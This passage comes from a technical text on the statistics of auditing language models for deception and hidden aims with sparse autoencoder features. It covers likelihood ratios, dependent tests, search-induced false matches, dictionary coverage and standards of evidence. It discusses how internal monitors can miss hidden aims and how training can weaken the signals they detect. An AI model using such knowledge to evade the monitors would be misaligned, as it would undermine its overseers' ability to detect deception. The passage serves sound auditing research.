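In the auditing games, researchers could check every answer because they had planted the behaviour themselves. An auditor of a real model can't do that, so when a worrying feature fires, or a search for such features finds nothing, the auditor has to judge how strong the evidence is. That depends on how often the test raises a false alarm and how often it misses a real problem. Researchers have rarely published these error rates for features, so the worked examples in this section use invented numbers.

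### What a flag is worth

A feature's hit rate is the share of deceptive transcripts on which it fires, which is the same thing as its sensitivity. Its false-alarm rate is the share of honest transcripts on which it fires. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule shows how to use it. If $D$ means that a transcript is deceptive, $H$ that it is honest and $F$ that the feature fires, then

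$$\frac{P(D\mid F)}{P(H\mid F)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(H)} \times \frac{P(F\mid D)}{P(F\mid H)}$$

The odds of deception after a flag are the odds before it times the likelihood ratio.

Suppose that 1% of a model's transcripts are deceptive, and that a feature fires on 80% of those and 2% of the honest ones. The likelihood ratio is 40, so a flag raises the odds of deception from 1:99 to 40:99, a probability of about 29%. Out of 10,000 transcripts, the feature fires on 80 of the 100 deceptive ones and 198 of the 9,900 honest ones, so most flags are false. If a second, independent test with a likelihood ratio of 5 is also positive, the odds rise to 200:99, a probability of about 67%.

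An auditor usually has to guess how common deception is, and the probability that a flagged transcript is deceptive depends heavily on that guess. If only one transcript in 10,000 were deceptive, the same flag would imply a probability of 0.4%.

The false-alarm rate matters just as much, and a small sample gives a poor estimate of it. If an auditor tries the feature on 100 honest transcripts and sees two false alarms, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%. Over that range, the probability of deception after a flag in the first example could be anywhere from 77% down to 10%. The honest transcripts must also resemble the ones under audit. A feature that fires on 2% of ordinary chats might fire on 30% of honest conversations about fraud. In conversations about fraud, a flag would then raise the probability of deception from 1% to only 2.6%.

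### When two tests are really one

Multiplying the two likelihood ratios was valid only because the tests were independent among deceptive transcripts and also among honest ones. Within each group, knowing the result of one test did not help predict the result of the other.

Suppose the second test fires on half of all deceptive transcripts and a tenth of all honest ones, so its likelihood ratio is 5. If it is independent of the first, it fires on 40 of the 80 deceptive transcripts already flagged and about 20 of the 198 honest ones, so a transcript flagged by both tests has a 67% chance of being deceptive. But if the second test is another feature from the same SAE, both features might fire on honest transcripts that quote crime fiction. The second could then fire on 40% of the honest transcripts flagged by the first, while still firing on a tenth of honest transcripts overall. Both tests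 would flag 40 deceptive transcripts and about 79 honest ones, so the second flag would raise the probability of deception from 29% to only 34%.

Tests can also share a dataset or a labelling model. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, stores the results of many fuzzing tests, which check a label against passages with marked tokens. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 of these tests on 500 random GPT-2 features. The site had trimmed each passage around the feature's strongest token, so that token was exactly in the middle of 91% of the passages where the feature fired. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to firing and non-firing passages, was 98%, compared with 84% for the language models that read the labels. Chen had to reconstruct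 the marks, and the rule's score fell to 88% when the marks in non-firing passages were assumed to be placed at random.

The layout of these passages could therefore produce high scores from two different language models, so the two scores are not independent evidence for a label. But the models don't seem to have used this shortcut, since they rarely followed the middle token in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. The labels were also informative on new passages cut at random positions, where one scoring model's predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the feature's true activity. The correlation fell to 0.01 when Chen shuffled the labels. An auditor can run the same check on any label score by giving the judge the wrong label.

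Reconstruction error and ablation effect can share a flaw, so a low error and a large effect may not be separate reasons to trust a feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* traces errors in both measurements to a few enormous values that many language models produce, which put 70% to 99.9% of the variance in their middle layers along a single direction. A TopK SAE can rebuild this direction from several features that each point partly along it, as long as their other components cancel out. Ablating one of these features upsets the cancellation and damages the model's output, regardless of the feature's label.

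In the five worst-affected models, about 44 to 48 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no match in another training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. When the researchers removed the dominant direction before training the SAE, most of the top 50 had a match. An auditor who chooses features by their ablation effects should therefore check how far each one points along this direction.

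An auditor can account for dependence between two tests by measuring the second test's hit and false-alarm rates only on transcripts that the first test flagged. The most independent second test is often a record of what the model did, such as a log showing whether it ran a test it reported running, because the log doesn't depend on the SAE or its labels.

### Matches that come from searching

Suppose an auditor has eight deceptive transcripts and eight honest ones, and searches a dictionary of 65,536 features for one that fires on all of the first group and none of the second. Suppose no feature tracks deception, and each fires on any given transcript half the time for unrelated reasons. A single feature then has a chance of $(1/2)^{16}$, or 1 in 65,536, of separating the groups perfectly. The dictionary will contain one such feature on average, and at least one about 63% of the time if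 the features fire independently. A perfect match is therefore at most 1/0.63, or about 1.6, times as likely when some feature tracks deception as when none does. But if the auditor tests that one feature on eight new transcripts of each kind, its chance of passing by luck is again 1 in 65,536, so a second success is strong evidence that the first wasn't luck.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a well-known 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. The paper reproduces the mistake in a BERT model with random weights. Several of the main directions of variation in the model's activations correlated significantly, at the usual 5% level, with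 whether sentences from film reviews were positive.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a correction designed for large searches. The method gives each feature a "knockoff", an artificial feature that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the answer. A classifier learns to predict the answer from both sets. If $W_j$ is the size of the classifier's weight on feature $j$ minus the size of its weight on the knockoff, an irrelevant feature is as likely to have a negative $W_j$ as a positive one. The number of strongly negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are flukes. The method picks the lowest threshold $t$ for which

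$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

and keeps the features with $W_j$ of at least $t$. On average, no more than about 10% of them should be flukes.

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features in an SAE for a small Pythia model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews, and 129 of the features passed. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% carry no relevant signal, but this doesn't follow, since a feature with a weak but real link to sentiment could also fail. The guarantee also depends on approximating the features' strengths with a bell curve. The method also began by discarding all but the most active features, which could remove a rare one that the auditor needs.

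Correcting for the number of tests and using new data guard against luck, but a random feature can still have a real, repeatable correlation with a concept. For example, it might respond to a word that often appears alongside the concept. *SAE-Audit* looked for features matching 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or allergy, that experts had marked in the entry criteria for clinical trials. On held-out text, the best learned feature had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity) above 0.5 for 58 of the attributes. The best feature from a random dictionary did so for 19. Without this control, an auditor who found 58 matches would not know that a random dictionary could produce about a third as many.

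Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found that this problem grows with dictionary size. In image models, an untrained SAE matched human-labelled attributes better as it gained features, because there were more to choose from, so the researchers subtract its score from the trained SAE's. They also test the chosen features on pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as the same bird with a plain or spotted breast. For TopK SAEs trained on bird pictures, larger dictionaries generally produced better matches, but beyond a fairly small size, the chosen features responded much less reliably when the attribute changed. Some of these features were probably tracking something that usually accompanies the attribute. An auditor could write similar pairs of transcripts, identical except for whether the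 model admits a mistake.

Auditors can search through tests as well as features. There are many layers, steering strengths and ways of scoring the output to try, and 20 independent attempts at the 5% level produce at least one false success 64% of the time. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, prevented this by recording its plan before any held-out results for a model were examined. The plan specified the data split, the layers to test, the method for finding the directions, and six predictions, each with a numerical pass mark. The study then reported the failures as well as the successes.

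An auditor should select controls the same way as the feature being tested. If the auditor picks the best of 65,536 features, the fair comparison is the best of 65,536 control features that fire about as often, not one typical control.

### How much an empty search rules out

An empty search depends on one more number, the dictionary's coverage. This is the probability that the dictionary contains a usable feature for whatever the auditor is looking for. If coverage is $c$, the hit rate with a suitable feature is $h$, and the false-alarm rate of the whole search is $f$, the probability of finding nothing when something is hidden is

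$$P(\text{empty}\mid\text{hidden}) = c\,(1-h) + (1-c)(1-f)$$

The first term covers the case where the dictionary has the feature but the search misses it. The second covers the case where the dictionary lacks the feature, so only a false alarm could make the auditor suspicious. If nothing is hidden, the search comes up empty with probability $1-f$.

Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% probability that a model has a hidden aim, the hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 2%. The result then depends on coverage:

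| Coverage | Chance of an empty search if there is a hidden aim | Probability of a hidden aim after an empty search | Probability of a hidden aim after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.2% | 9.3% | 35% |
| 50% | 59.0% | 6.3% | 69% |
| 90% | 27.8% | 3.1% | 80% |
| 100% | 20.0% | 2.2% | 82% |

At 10% coverage, an auditor learns almost nothing from an empty search, but a flag more than triples the probability. A flag from a poor dictionary can therefore be reason enough to investigate further, even when an empty search isn't enough to conclude that nothing is there.

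A low hit rate also weakens the evidence from an empty search. If the hit rate were 36%, as in the earlier bribery example, the probability after an empty search would be 7.1% even at 90% coverage. Training can also weaken the signals that internal monitors detect, so a hit rate measured on one version of a model may overstate the hit rate on the next.

Searching a second dictionary helps only if it covers concepts that the first one lacks. Two dictionaries with 50% coverage would together cover 75% of concepts if their gaps were independent, but only 50% if they had the same gaps. Since rare features are less likely to reappear in another run, a second run may fill some gaps. But if the training text hardly mentions a concept, every dictionary trained on it will probably lack a feature for that concept.

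*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, lists other reasons a search can fail. The auditor may have looked in the wrong part of the model, the SAE may be unable to represent a concept that involves several dimensions, or the encoder may fail to activate a suitable feature. Each needs a different remedy, so a larger dictionary won't always help.

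### How complete are real dictionaries?

The most direct evidence on coverage comes from checking a dictionary for concepts the model is known to have. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. For each such concept, Templeton and colleagues took the five features that fired most strongly on its name and checked whether any of their labels specifically described it. In their dictionary of 34 million features, they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. If a dictionary covered hidden aims as well as this one covered London boroughs, an empty search in the example above would lower the probability from 10% to 5.5%.

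Rare concepts were much less likely to have features. The largest dictionary had about 12 million features that ever fired, and roughly an even chance of containing one for a concept mentioned slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion such features to have an even chance of including a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding them all would take much more compute than training the model had.

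Several features can represent a concept together, so the information can be present even without a dedicated feature. A dictionary with no "sabotage" feature might have one for software faults and another for doing things on purpose, and both might fire when the model plans sabotage. An auditor who searches only for labels that mention sabotage would miss both features.

Results on artificial data are less encouraging. Most of the SAE designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested recovered only 7% to 9% of a mix of common and rare concepts. Coverage can also change sharply with a single setting. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment with 128 known concepts in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them when 20 features could fire at once, but only 23.4% when 50 could.

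In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied SAE error, the part of the activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct, in hundreds of public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They could typically predict about half of this error with a linear function of the original activation. The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, which suggests that it includes features a larger dictionary would learn.

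The other, unpredictable half stayed about the same size in the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied, as long as the number of features firing at once didn't change. It also seems to contain fewer undiscovered features. When they trained a new SAE on each half, the one for the unpredictable half reconstructed its data less well and had less predictive labels, though each gap was only about five percentage points. Adding either half back to the reconstruction improved the model's next-word predictions roughly in proportion to that half's size, so the model uses information that the dictionary leaves out.

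They also found that larger SAEs mostly had trouble with the same tokens as smaller ones. This suggests that searches in dictionaries of different sizes are not independent, at least within one family of SAEs.

Reported reconstruction scores can hide how much is missing. If a share $w$ of the variance lies along the dominant direction described earlier, the total unexplained share is

$$U = w\,U_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

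*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in Qwen 2.5 7B, the dominant direction holds all but about 1/890 of the variance. The researchers' SAE reconstructed that direction almost perfectly but missed 33% of the remaining variance. That was only 0.33/890, or about 0.04%, of the total, so the SAE appeared to explain 99.96% of the variance. Across the models they tested, the SAEs missed 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. These SAEs were fairly small, with four features for each dimension of the activation, so larger ones might miss less.

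None of these percentages measures the coverage used in the Bayes calculation. Shi and colleagues warn that measures of what an SAE leaves unexplained have different denominators and are not interchangeable. A rare concept may account for almost none of the variance, so an SAE that explains 99% of the variance could lack a feature for that concept while another that explains only 70% has one.

An auditor could estimate coverage more directly by choosing 50 known concepts about as rare and abstract as the target, confirming with probes that the model's activations carry them, and counting how many the search finds. Klotz and colleagues made a similar comparison for pictures and found that even the best groups of three features identified human-labelled attributes much less well than probes on the full activations. If the target is a hidden aim, the hard part would be choosing known concepts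 that are similar enough to it.

### Proposed standards of evidence

Several groups have proposed standards for claims about features. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence separately for four kinds of claim, with a moderate grade between the two extremes summarised here:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The label describes the feature | Selected examples on which it fires | Correct predictions on difficult new texts, including ones that would fit similar features |
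| The feature predicts an outcome | A correlation in the data used to find it | Success on other kinds of data, against a baseline with the same information |
| The model uses the feature | Features that fire together, or an edit without proper controls | Edits that change one meaning, allow for reconstruction error and rule out other pathways |
| The feature controls behaviour | A few chosen successes | A fair comparison with other methods, with checks for side effects and lasting effects |

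A false claim would usually fail the stronger tests, so passing them has a higher likelihood ratio. Grading each claim separately also keeps an auditor from demanding too much. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature can be useful for control even when the explanation of how it works is wrong.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* puts more emphasis on alternative explanations. It asks researchers to say exactly what they are explaining, how well the explanation fits, how uncertain it is, and whether it does better than one produced by the same analysis of a randomised network. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report them all. Under this standard, an auditor who can't tell whether a feature represents "deception" or "secrecy" would report both labels. The paper argues that this need not take much work, since 20 random controls are enough to reach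 a p-value below 0.05. It exempts exploratory work, so an auditor could still use a poorly tested feature to decide where to look.

*Case Study*, an unsigned web page that applies a framework called mechanistic validity, is more critical. It assesses SAE features by standards from philosophy of science, neuroscience, pharmacology, measurement theory and interpretability research, and rates them weak overall on all five. Its main concerns are whether another method or another training run finds the same features, and whether a different label would fit equally well. These are reasonable questions, but some of its verdicts are too harsh. For example, it lists the unintended effects of steering as untested, but Duan measured them in four models.

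The page also suggests rejecting a "deception" label if steering with the feature doesn't make the model more deceptive. This test could reject a good feature, because Anthropic found that strong steering towards misconduct sometimes made Claude refuse instead. The page argues that poor agreement between training runs limits how valid any feature can be, but a direction's measured effects don't depend on whether another run finds it.

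Barez and colleagues recommend testing whether removing a feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether adding it is enough to produce the concept, and whether it affects anything else. They also consider evidence stronger when a finding holds across several SAE designs. But different designs can share a flaw. In the models with the most dominant directions, the features with the largest ablation effects tended to be ones that did not reappear. This happened with TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, but not with SAEs that penalize firing strength, so agreement among the first three designs would have added little evidence.

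The grades in the table and in *Case Study* are also words like "strong" and "weak", which an auditor can't put into Bayes' rule. A feature could earn a strong grade for its label and still miss two thirds of the cases that matter. Both schemes mainly assess features that somebody has already found, so neither sets a minimum coverage for treating an empty search as reassuring.
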